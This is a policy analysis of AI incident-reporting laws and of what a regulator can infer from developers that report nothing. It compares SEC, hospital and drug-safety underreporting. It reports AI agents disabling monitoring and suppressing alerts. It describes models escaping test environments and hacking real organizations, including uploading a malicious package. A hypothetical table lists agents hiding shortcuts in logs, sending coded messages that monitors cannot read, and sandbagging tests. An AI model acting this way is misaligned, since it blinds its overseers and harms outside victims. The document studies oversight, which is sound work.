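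"Materially increased" is especially hard to apply because the law doesn't specify a baseline. Suppose an incident suggests that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. A developer that had previously estimated 0.1% has discovered a tenfold increase. A developer that had already estimated 1% could argue that the incident showed no increase because it only confirmed that estimate. On that reading, the more dangerous a developer thinks its models are, the less it has to report. A court might reject the argument and compare the model with one that doesn't deceive its developer, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

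A developer may also dispute whether its model caused the harm. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's admissions system and a patient died in an ambulance on the way to another city, the European wording, "directly or indirectly leads to", would probably cover the death. California requires the loss of control to have caused the death, and a developer might blame the hospital's lack of a backup. For catastrophic risks, SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. A developer could claim this exclusion if its agent did the damage with ordinary hacking tools.

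The European Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but Freshfields notes that it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not to reports under Article 55. The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers somewhat more willing to file when they're unsure whether an event qualifies.

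New York's legislature tried to limit one kind of delay in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The 72-hour deadline could start when a developer learned facts sufficient to establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so the developer couldn't wait for its lawyers to be certain. But it still had to decide which facts would amount to an incident, and a developer that read "catastrophic risk" narrowly might never form that belief.

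In October, for example, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The agents were in ordinary internal use, so OpenAI would find it hard to invoke the exclusion for tests. If the agents actually suppressed alerts to hide something, they deceived their developer. OpenAI had to decide first whether that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the public doesn't know what it decided.

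### Ten events and two readings

Suppose two developers have the same ten events in a year, none of which injures anyone or causes large losses. One reads the deception category broadly and the other narrowly. Both find all ten events and file a report whenever they believe the law requires one.

| Event | Broad reading | Narrow reading, with reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent edits its log to hide a shortcut in a coding task | Report | No report: no catastrophic risk |
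| Agent turns off a monitor that was slowing it down | Report | No report: it hid nothing |
| Agent escapes a hacking test and disguises its traffic | Report | No report: it was in a test |
| Agents exchange coded messages that the monitor can't read | Report | No report: efficient, not deceptive |
| Model deliberately does badly on a biology test | Report | No report: it was in a test |
| Agent conceals its use of a stolen password | Report | No report: no catastrophic risk |
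| Agent overloads a small website | No report | No report: no deception |
| Agent submits a false form to a public office | No report | No report: it didn't deceive the developer |
| Agent deletes a customer's database by mistake | No report | No report: an honest error |
| Outsider tries and fails to steal the weights | No report | No report: no access |

The developer that interprets "incident" broadly files six reports and the one that interprets it narrowly files none, although their models behaved identically. An official who compared the two totals would probably conclude that the second developer was safer.

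Unraveling can't correct the mistake, because it would require a safe developer to show the regulator something that a developer with a lenient reading of the reporting criteria couldn't. Either developer can sincerely write "we had no reportable incidents" under its own reading, so a law against false statements doesn't help.

Suppose half of all developers had a year like this one and half had no such events, and that half of each group read the law broadly. Out of 100 developers, the 25 broad readers with a bad year file reports. The other 75 are silent, including 25 that had a bad year but read the law narrowly. Silence lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that a silent developer had a bad year only from 50% to 33%, even though every developer found all its events and obeyed the law as it understood it.

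The regulator could make a much better estimate if it knew how each developer read the definition. If a developer that read it broadly reported nothing, the regulator would know that none of the six kinds of event had happened. It would learn nothing from the silence of a developer that read the definition narrowly, so its estimate would stay at 50%.

Reporting costs also give developers a reason to read the law narrowly. At the illustrative $5 million per report, a developer that reads it broadly pays $30 million a year for that interpretation and also looks worse than its rival. Some developers will keep the broad reading out of principle or caution, but others will notice their rivals' narrower reading and may adopt it. If 90% of developers came to read the law narrowly, a lack of reports would lower the estimated probability of a bad year only from 50% to about 47%.

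#### Honest error and concealment

A developer may sincerely but wrongly decide that an event doesn't count. Another may want to hide the same kind of event and ask its lawyers for a memo explaining why it doesn't count. Neither files a report, and if the event later becomes public, both can produce a memo. The regulator would need emails or witnesses to tell which developer was sincere.

This ambiguity weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example, filing costs $5 million, concealment has a 20% chance of exposure, and the state can prove knowledge in half of the exposed cases. When the definition is not in dispute, filing is cheaper only if the developer's other losses would exceed $49 million on top of the $1 million fine. If courts also accept the developer's reading half of the time, and the fine and other losses follow only when they don't, the chance of facing those losses falls from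 10% to 5%. The other losses would then have to exceed $99 million for filing to be cheaper.

Outsiders can challenge a developer's reading of the law when the facts are public. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog could make its claim because the release was public. But if only the developer knows about an incident, nobody else can challenge its decision not to report it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear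 whether anyone was complying.

### Material cyber incidents at listed companies

Publicly traded American companies have had similar discretion since December 18, 2023. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material". An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which wrote the rule, requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay.

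Some of the first companies to file weren't sure that the rule applied to them. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both used Item 1.05 to disclose that hackers linked to the Russian state had got into employees' email, but said the incidents had not materially affected their operations. They were reading the rule broadly, perhaps because filing too readily carries less legal risk than not filing.

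On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, issued a statement encouraging companies to use Item 8.01 of the form, instead of Item 1.05, for incidents that were immaterial or that they hadn't yet assessed. Item 8.01 is voluntary and covers anything a company thinks investors might want to know. Gerding worried that investors would otherwise be unable to tell which incidents were material. Companies took the advice and used Item 8.01 for many disclosures that would probably have appeared under Item 1.05.

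Fewer companies reported material incidents under Item 1.05 after May 2024 because companies had started reporting doubtful cases elsewhere, not because hackers had become less active. Companies made this change after a staff statement that left the rule itself unchanged. A similar statement from California's Office of Emergency Services about what "materially increased" means could also raise or lower the number of AI incident reports.

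Only a few dozen of the several thousand companies that file with the SEC disclosed an incident under either item in the rule's first year. It's impossible to tell from the filings alone whether most incidents were immaterial or companies set a high bar for materiality.

Even so, the SEC's rule gives companies less discretion than the AI laws do. Courts have interpreted materiality for decades, while nobody has litigated the meaning of "materially increased catastrophic risk". Form 8-K filings are public, so a customer who receives a breach notice or a journalist who hears of an attack can check whether the company told investors. A company that is unsure whether an incident is material can disclose it under Item 8.01 without conceding that it is. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports about models too small to count as frontier models, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, but it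 has no equivalent provision for doubtful incidents involving the largest models.

In May 2025, a group of banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the Item 1.05 rule, arguing that early public disclosure can help attackers and confuse investors. Most of that objection doesn't apply to SB 53, because its reports are confidential.

### Should developers have this discretion?

Developers usually understand an event better than a regulator does. Deciding whether an agent disguised its traffic or just used an unusual protocol may require access to the model, its instructions and the engineers who set up the task. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, describes this as the reason SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management, while government bodies check their claims. A definition that left no room for judgment would also need a list of prohibited behaviors,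 and models would soon behave in ways the list didn't cover.

Discretion also spares the regulator many trivial reports. Suppose developers have 1,000 doubtful events a year, of which ten reveal a serious new danger. If a short report takes two hours to read, one official would need about a year to read all 1,000. Developers that filtered the events well might send 60 reports that included nine of the ten dangerous events, and the official could study each report properly.

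But the developer, who knows the most about an event, also has the most to lose from reporting it. An event that reveals a serious danger is more likely to lead to an investigation or a delayed product, so the developer has a stronger reason to decide that it doesn't qualify. The 60 reports might then include only three of the ten dangerous events, and the regulator wouldn't know that the other seven were missing. Saving one official's time is a small benefit compared with that risk, given what frontier developers spend on a single training run.

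Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often can't know whether an event involved deception, or indicates a greater risk, until someone has investigated it. SB 53 therefore makes reporting depend on the findings of an investigation that the report would prompt. A developer can file early and amend the report when it learns more, but it must first have decided that the event qualifies.

The expertise argument is much stronger for letting the developer interpret an event than for letting it decide whether the regulator hears about it. A developer could explain in its report why it considers an event harmless, and the regulator could disagree. If the developer decides not to file, nobody outside the company can check its reasoning. A report on a doubtful event also shows the regulator that the developer reads the definition broadly. If that developer later files nothing, the absence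 of reports is better evidence that no incidents occurred than it would be from a company that has never filed.

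## What do rivals' reports say about a developer that reports nothing?

A regulator that has no reports from one developer may have some from its competitors. Frontier developers build similar models, hire some of the same outside testers and run many of the same tests. A *common cause* is a shared supplier, tool or method that can produce the same incident at several developers. When one developer reports an incident that could have had a common cause, others may well have had it too, including those that filed nothing. US road-safety officials once grew suspicious of an automaker because it had reported less than its peers.

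### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose several developers use the same testing company, and there is a 20% chance that the company's test environment has a serious flaw. Each developer has an 80% chance of an incident if the flaw exists, and a 5% chance from other causes if it doesn't. One developer has filed no incident reports, and its reporting probability r is 0.5.

Before the regulator hears from anyone else, the chance of an incident at this developer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%. Its silence lowers that to 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%.

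A rival's incident report raises the chance that the flaw exists from 20% to 80%. In 1,000 industries like this one, 200 would have the flaw, and the rival would have an incident in 160 of those and in 40 of the 800 without it. So 160 of the rival's 200 incidents, or 80%, come from industries with the flaw. The silent developer's chance of an incident, before counting its silence, rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 65%. With a 50% chance of silence after an incident, its silence lowers that to 0.325 / (0.325 + 0.35), or about 48%.

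A report from another rival raises the chance of the flaw to about 98%, and the silent developer's chance of an incident to about 65%. More reports add very little, because the chance of an incident would be only 67% even if the regulator were certain of the flaw.

| Rivals that have reported | Chance that the flaw exists | Silent developer's chance of an incident if r is 0.2 | If r is 0.5 | If r is 0.9 |
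|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| One | 80% | 60% | 48% | 16% |
| Two | 98% | 75% | 65% | 27% |

In every row, the developer's silence still lowers the odds of an incident, and with r at 0.5 it halves them, whatever the rivals have done. The rivals' reports raise the estimate, so a regulator whose estimate is 65% shouldn't tell the developer that its silence looks like an admission.

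The table leaves out rivals that have also reported nothing. If one rival has reported and two others that use the same testing company have not, the estimate for the silent developer falls from 48% to about 33%, because a real flaw would probably have produced more reports.

A rival's report can also change r, because a developer that reads about a competitor's incident may search its own records. If the search raises r from 0.5 to 0.8 and the developer is still silent after two reports, the probability that it had an incident is about 43%, not 65%. Silence a month after a rival's announcement is therefore better evidence of no incident than silence the next day, provided that the developer looked and would have reported what it found.

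### The disclosures of July to September 2026

Four developers made public disclosures in the summer of 2026 that appear to share a common cause. Much of the press coverage treated them as a single series, although OpenAI disclosed two separate things.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three break-ins |
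| July 27 | Anthropic tells the testing company Irregular and the three victims |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident with OpenAI's models |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| August 4 | OpenAI discloses its Irregular incident |
| August 5 | Meta confirms an incident after a press report |
| September 18 | Google confirms three incidents after a press report |

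Irregular runs hacking tests on AI developers' models before release. In a typical test, known as capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do without them.

#### Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems, and four of those six runs affected the same organization. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

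In the runs that hit the same victim, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website, and Claude attacked that website. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the last run, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Without the search, these break-ins might have stayed unknown to everyone involved.

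Anthropic also asked other developers to carry out similar reviews.

#### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI (2026) described much the same thing on August 4. Its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test, and one had attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. OpenAI added that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving "other labs". Anthropic was the only other lab that had reported publicly by then, so the plural suggested that at least one more developer was affected.

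On August 5, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an unnamed company and changed its internal systems. Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026). Meta confirmed the breach the same day and blamed Irregular's configuration.

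#### Google

Google said nothing publicly for another six weeks. On September 18 it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* story that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the other developers' incidents, and that Irregular had notified all "relevant labs" in late July.

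Accounts differ on when Google knew. 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Journal* story, says Irregular told Google in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives the end of July, which agrees with Irregular's statement. July is more plausible, because Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection until Anthropic's search. If so, Google kept quiet for about seven weeks after it found out.

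Google said Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company. Google therefore didn't consider the behavior misaligned, and compared it to the work of ethical hackers who look for flaws in return for a reward. According to 凤凰网's account of the same *Journal* story, Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, took a different view, saying that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and reveals no wider pattern.

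Anthropic's later research gives a reason to be careful with Google's explanation. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped when it realized its target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, in which it had accepted too readily what its models wrote about believing they were in a simulation. Google has published no comparable analysis, and three good outcomes are not many, since a model that stops only half the time would stop three times in a row one time in eight.

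### Hugging Face was a separate incident

The Hugging Face breach was separate from the Irregular incident, as OpenAI stated in August. It happened during an internal OpenAI test, on OpenAI's own systems.

The mechanism also differed. In the Irregular tests, someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. The test environment at OpenAI had no direct connection, and OpenAI found that its models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) draws the same distinction, but some other accounts group the incidents together. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), for instance, lists the Hugging Face breach among similar incidents and leaves out OpenAI's Irregular incident.

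An observer who took OpenAI's July 21 announcement as a sign of a flaw at Irregular would have raised their estimate for every other customer from 11% to 48%. The new estimate would have been about right for Anthropic, Meta and Google, but for the wrong reason. The announcement was no evidence about Irregular, though it did lead Anthropic to investigate.

The two do share a looser common cause. All of these developers were testing how well their models could hack, with safeguards off, in environments that were easier to escape than expected. A regulator that heard about the Hugging Face incident could reasonably have raised its estimate for every developer that ran such tests, though by much less than a known fault at a shared supplier would justify.

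### Why announcements come in clusters

Economists noticed long ago that companies in an industry tend to release news at about the same time. Two models explain how one company's disclosure can lead to others.

Ronald Dye and Sri Sridhar's *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (1995) extends Dye's earlier model, in which a seller with bad news can hide among sellers that have no news. In the extended version, companies tend to become informed together. When one discloses, investors conclude that the others probably have information too, so ignorance becomes a less plausible explanation for their silence.

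The earlier example can show the effect. Suppose there is an even chance that some event has informed most of the industry. If it has, 90% of sellers know their quality, and if it hasn't, 10% do. Buyers then think that a given seller is informed with probability 0.5, and sellers with quality below 0.41 stay silent. One seller discloses. That is nine times as likely if the event took place, so buyers now put the event at 90% and the chance that another seller is informed at 82%. The disclosure threshold falls to about 0.30, and a seller with quality 0.35, which was content to stay silent, now has to speak. (This treats each round separately and ignores any seller that sees the next round coming.)

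Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer's *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (2011) is about when companies disclose news. A company with mediocre news may wait in the hope that good market news will lift its share price. If bad market news arrives instead, investors think worse of every silent company, and one whose own news is less bad than investors now fear does best to release it at once. Good market news slows disclosure. Bad announcements therefore cluster. The result holds only if companies could have disclosed before the outside news arrived.

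Applied to incidents, the model implies that a wave of disclosures can consist mostly of the milder incidents, and that the developers still silent afterward are a mixture of those with no incidents and those with the worst. Suppose outsiders score each developer's worst incident from 0 to 10 and assume that a silent developer is at 2. A developer at 4 keeps quiet, because disclosing would make it look worse. If alarming disclosures by rivals then lead outsiders to assume 6, the same developer gains by disclosing, but a developer at 8 still doesn't.

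#### Do the models fit 2026?

Anthropic's July 30 post reads a little like one from the developer at level 4. It listed how Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its models had used an open path and hadn't needed a new vulnerability to get out. But Anthropic had found the incidents six days before it published, so it can't have been holding them back for a good moment.

Most of the disclosures came close together simply because the incidents were discovered close together. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular checked its logs and told its other customers.

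Google could choose when to disclose, and it did the opposite of what Acharya and colleagues would predict. By its own account its incident was mild, and three rivals had disclosed theirs by August 5, yet it waited until the *Journal* called. One explanation is that few outsiders suspected Google in August, so staying silent did it little harm. The call made exposure close to certain, which gave Google a much stronger reason to disclose than the rivals' announcements had.

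Four developers disclosed Irregular incidents, two of them, Meta and Google, because journalists prompted them. Without that prompting, an observer might have counted only two affected developers and found the others' silence mildly reassuring.

### What could an observer have inferred about Google in August?

By August 5, three developers had described the flaw, so its existence was no longer in doubt. It was still unclear whether Google had run the same tests. ComplexDiscovery named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients of Irregular and didn't mention Google. But Irregular describes its partners as "the world's top frontier AI labs", which suggests that Google is one of them.

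The table uses the same numbers as before, except that the flaw is now certain. Here r is the chance that Google would have publicly disclosed an incident by then if it had had one.

| Chance that Google ran the same tests | Chance of an incident at Google if r is 0.5 | If r is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 4% |
| 25% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 27% | 37% |
| 100% | 67% | 76% |

An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that Google was Irregular's customer should have put the chance that Google was hiding something at about 30%. That is high enough to justify asking Google, but much too low to justify a public accusation. Someone who knew that Google had run the tests could have raised the estimate to about 70%. Most of the uncertainty was about whether Google was a customer, which either company could easily have clarified.

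The 80% in the calculation also needs justification. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement from mid-August, puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 16,000 runs to have an 80% chance of at least one incident, and with 2,000 runs the chance would be only about 18%. Irregular says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, so either number of runs is possible. A smaller customer could easily have used the same faulty environment without having an incident.

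#### A misleading clue

Irregular's statement would have misled a trusting reader about Google, which was also affected but did not comment until about a month after the post. The opening summary said that Irregular had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had commented by then, so a reader would naturally infer that nobody else was affected.

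Further down, the same post said that the timing had allowed Irregular and "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures, which conflicts with the earlier "all" but is easy to miss. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular had also declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those of the three developers. The post gave no total either. Irregular's refusal was better evidence than the summary, because a company that knows the answer is no has little reason to withhold it, although a confidentiality agreement might oblige it to refuse either way.

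### Developers that have disclosed nothing

Sabin described Google as "one of the only" AI labs that hadn't yet disclosed a breach of this kind. Whether it is fair to assume that the remaining developers are next depends on what each of them does.

For a developer that used Irregular's tests in the first half of 2026, the estimated chance of an incident should start high. Irregular said in September that it had notified all the relevant labs, so an affected developer knows about its incident. If a developer is silent, it must either have had no incident or have decided not to disclose one. Google went seven weeks without disclosing, which shows that a large company with a professional security team can make that decision.

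If a developer never used Irregular, the four disclosures are almost no evidence that it had this particular flaw, and the 3% in the table is about right. The developer might still have a similar problem with another tester. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes the head of Gray Swan, another testing firm, as saying that the industry probably needs new best practices, which doesn't suggest that only Irregular was careless.

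Other developers do little testing of their models' hacking ability, and a developer can't have an incident in a test it didn't run. Such a developer is being honest when it reports nothing, but the lack of reports shouldn't reassure anyone, because the developer knows less about what its model would do once customers have it.

A developer that had searched its records and found no incidents could say so, and readers would learn more from that than from silence. The statement wouldn't prove that there were no incidents, since a search can miss some, as Anthropic's first search missed one from January. A regulator could also ask each silent developer directly whether it has found any.

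### One event or four?

Irregular argued in August that the disclosures after July 30 all referred to one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) largely accepts this and concludes that the episode is mostly about managing suppliers. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

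Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. Four disclosures that go back to one open connection are little better than a single disclosure as evidence of how often frontier developers lose control of their models. A regulator that counted them as four independent failures would conclude that the industry was in much worse shape than the evidence shows. But because the rivals' incidents share a cause, their disclosures are informative about whether another Irregular customer had one too.

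Woodward is more convincing about the details. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, the one with the unfortunate company name. Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one of them involved that name. All three had the open connection, but the models did different things with it. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's go back to April, and the one it found later was from January.

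The number of victims is uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic's first disclosure involved three organizations, Google's three, and OpenAI's and Meta's one each, for a total of eight. However, Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, so several developers may have been describing the same company, which none of them has named.

The AISI hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real organizations produced a smaller cluster of incidents in the same weeks. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it allowed, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving Anthropic's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that Anthropic's agent had left in public view, so one developer's incident directly helped cause another's. The arithmetic above assumes that incidents are independent once it is known whether the flaw exists,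 and cases like this one violate that assumption.

AISI told OpenAI on August 3 and published its own account a day later, so neither developer could have kept quiet for long. Irregular instead left each customer to make its own announcement, and it took seven weeks for the public to learn about all four.

### What carries over to confidential reports

Everything in this sequence happened in public. The Record noted in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified any regulator. SB 53's definitions are narrow, so they may not have had to in California. It is therefore quite possible that none of the four developers reported anything to a regulator.

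The calculation works just as well with confidential reports, but only the regulator can do it, and only if the reports go to the same office. If one developer had filed only in Brussels and another only in Sacramento, neither regulator would have seen a pattern.

If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report, Anthropic would probably not have been prompted to look, Irregular might not have found its open connection until much later, and Google might never have learned what Gemini had done in May. California's annual summary of incidents is a poor substitute for a public report because it is anonymized and can be up to a year late. This is one drawback of confidential filing, unless the regulator passes the warning on.

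The pressure Dye and Sridhar describe disappears too. If a developer doesn't know that its rival has reported, it has no reason to think anyone suspects it. The regulator's private estimate might have risen from 11% to 48%, and the developer would carry on as before.

Another gap is that companies that only test models, such as Irregular, have no obligation to file incident reports. Irregular knew about all four developers' incidents by the end of July, before any one developer knew about all four.

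### Better monitoring looks like a worse record

A developer that reports no incidents has probably still had one, so it is usually wrong to rank it as safer than a developer that reports one.

Suppose two developers use the same faulty environment, and each has an 80% chance of an incident. One monitors its tests closely and has an r of 0.9, while the other barely monitors them and has an r of 0.1. The careful developer reports an incident, so the chance that it had one is 100%. The careless developer reports nothing, and the chance that it had one is 0.72 / 0.92, or about 78%, barely below the original 80%. The gap between 100% and 78% comes from the difference in monitoring, so it is not evidence that the careful developer's models behave worse.

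From that point on, the careful developer is probably safer, because it has found the fault and can fix it. After its July disclosure, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify that their environments are sealed before each test and to tell models explicitly what they may attack. A developer that doesn't know it has the same fault will have done none of this, except where its supplier did it for it. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's source.

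Some developers, though, report more incidents because they have more of them, and good monitoring doesn't excuse a model that breaks into a hospital's computer systems. To tell whether a developer has more incidents or just finds more of them, a regulator would need to know how many tests it ran, since six bad runs in 141,006 is a far lower rate than six in 500, and how thoroughly it searched the results.

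Treating the developers that report incidents as the least safe would also reduce the number of reports. If a bad reputation with the regulator added $2 million to the $5 million filing cost in the earlier example, the losses needed to make filing worthwhile would rise from $24 million to $34 million. Some developers would stop filing, and the regulator would lose reports it had used to decide where else to look.

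Suspicion of silent developers partly offsets the disadvantage of reporting. A developer that reports an incident looks far worse than a silent customer of the same supplier if the regulator assumes the silent one had no incident. If the regulator instead sees a 65% chance that the silent customer had one, the reporter loses much less by coming forward. A developer that has searched thoroughly and found nothing also then has a reason to show how it searched.

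## How often has silence hidden incidents in other industries?

To tell how many incidents a developer leaves out of its reports, a regulator needs a separate count from someone who doesn't rely on those reports. Nobody has made such a count for frontier AI, but researchers and officials have made several for hospitals and medicines. Outsiders have also caught carmakers and a driverless-car company leaving out information.

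### Hospitals

The Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, has twice compared hospitals' own records of harm with patients' charts. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Coders and nurses screened the records for signs of possible harm. Physicians then reviewed 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake.

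HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had captured the event. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but those systems had captured only 40 of the 293 events for which hospitals gave answers, or 14%. They had captured 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled someone. The true figure may be somewhat above 14%, because the hospitals answered two years later and some may have lost records or been reluctant to hand them over.

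Hospital administrators thought staff hadn't recognized 62% of all events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but hadn't reported this time. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. An infection is harder to recognize than a fall because it develops over days and can look like an ordinary complication.

A nurse who saw an infection and wrongly thought it routine had found the event, but the hospital as a whole had not, because its managers never heard about it. The same can happen at an AI company when an engineer dismisses a monitor's warning as a false alarm.

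State laws required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events, and hospitals reported three events to the states. In *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, HHS OIG found that most of the missing reports were for events that the hospital's own system had never captured. It concluded that hospitals were more likely failing to identify events than neglecting to report known ones.

#### The 2025 follow-up

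HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, and found 299 harm events. Hospitals responded about 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had missed 49% of the 266, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, which leaves 94 captured events (35%). Hospitals were again no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

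The rise from 14% to 35% suggests real progress, but part of the rise may be because the later study also counted surveillance systems other than incident reporting.

A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined whether hospitals reported the 94 captured events to government. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals reported five. They reported one of the eight events that states required and four of the nine required by the federal infection-tracking system. (Two events had to be reported to both.) Two of the seven events that hospitals didn't report to states had contributed to a patient's death.

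These hospitals had found the events, so the failure was in reporting them. Staff at one hospital didn't report a gut infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but physicians who reviewed the case found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals didn't know whether they had filed a report. HHS OIG counted those events as unreported, which may make reporting look worse than it was. With only 15 events, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 60%.

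Hospitals captured between 35% and 51% of harm events, depending on how unclear cases are counted, and reported a third of the captured events that the rules covered. If they capture reportable events as often as other harm, multiplying these rates gives a rough reporting probability, r, of 12% to 17%. Silence from such a hospital would lower a 30% prior probability of an incident only to 26% or 27%.

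Even an obvious event can go unreported. A September 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization among Medicare-enrolled residents. The homes very likely knew about these falls.

### Medicines

When a doctor or pharmacist suspects that a drug has harmed a patient, they can report it to a national or regional authority, but in most places reporting has long been voluntary. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported to the authorities. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

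Professionals reported serious reactions only slightly more often. The median under-reporting rate was 85% in 19 studies of specific severe reactions to specific drugs, and 95% in five hospital studies of more serious reactions. Hazell and Shakir accepted studies regardless of method, so the 94% figure is a better guide to the general size of the problem than to any one country's rate.

Later research has mostly asked why people don't report. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies and found that the reasons had changed little since their 2009 review. Ignorance, such as the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 56 of the studies. Lethargy, which includes lack of time as well as lack of interest, came up in 55. Fear of a lawsuit came up in only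 19, where an average of about 20% of respondents cited it. People may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being afraid, but the surveys suggest that small inconveniences prevent more reports than deliberate concealment does.

#### When Canada made reporting compulsory

Canada's Vanessa's Law has required hospitals to report serious drug reactions since December 16, 2019. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) tested the law's effect at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec. The researchers read the records of 500 randomly chosen patients, 125 from each year from 2018 to 2021, and found 302 serious events. The hospital had reported none of them, before or after the law took effect.

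The hospital did file 76 reports on other patients in the law's first two years, when it had about 32,000 hospitalizations. If serious events were as frequent in those hospitalizations as among the sampled patients in 2020 and 2021, there would have been about 20,700 events, and the hospital would have reported fewer than 4 in every 1,000. At that rate, finding no reports in the sample is unsurprising.

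The comparison makes the hospital look worse than it should, because Lavallée and colleagues counted any serious event in a patient taking medicine unless something else was proven to be the cause. Many of the patients were seriously ill, so some of the 302 events probably had causes other than the drugs.

The law had some effect nationally. Western Standard cites a government evaluation in which hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9% after reporting became compulsory. This shows that hospitals filed more reports, but not what fraction of reactions they report.

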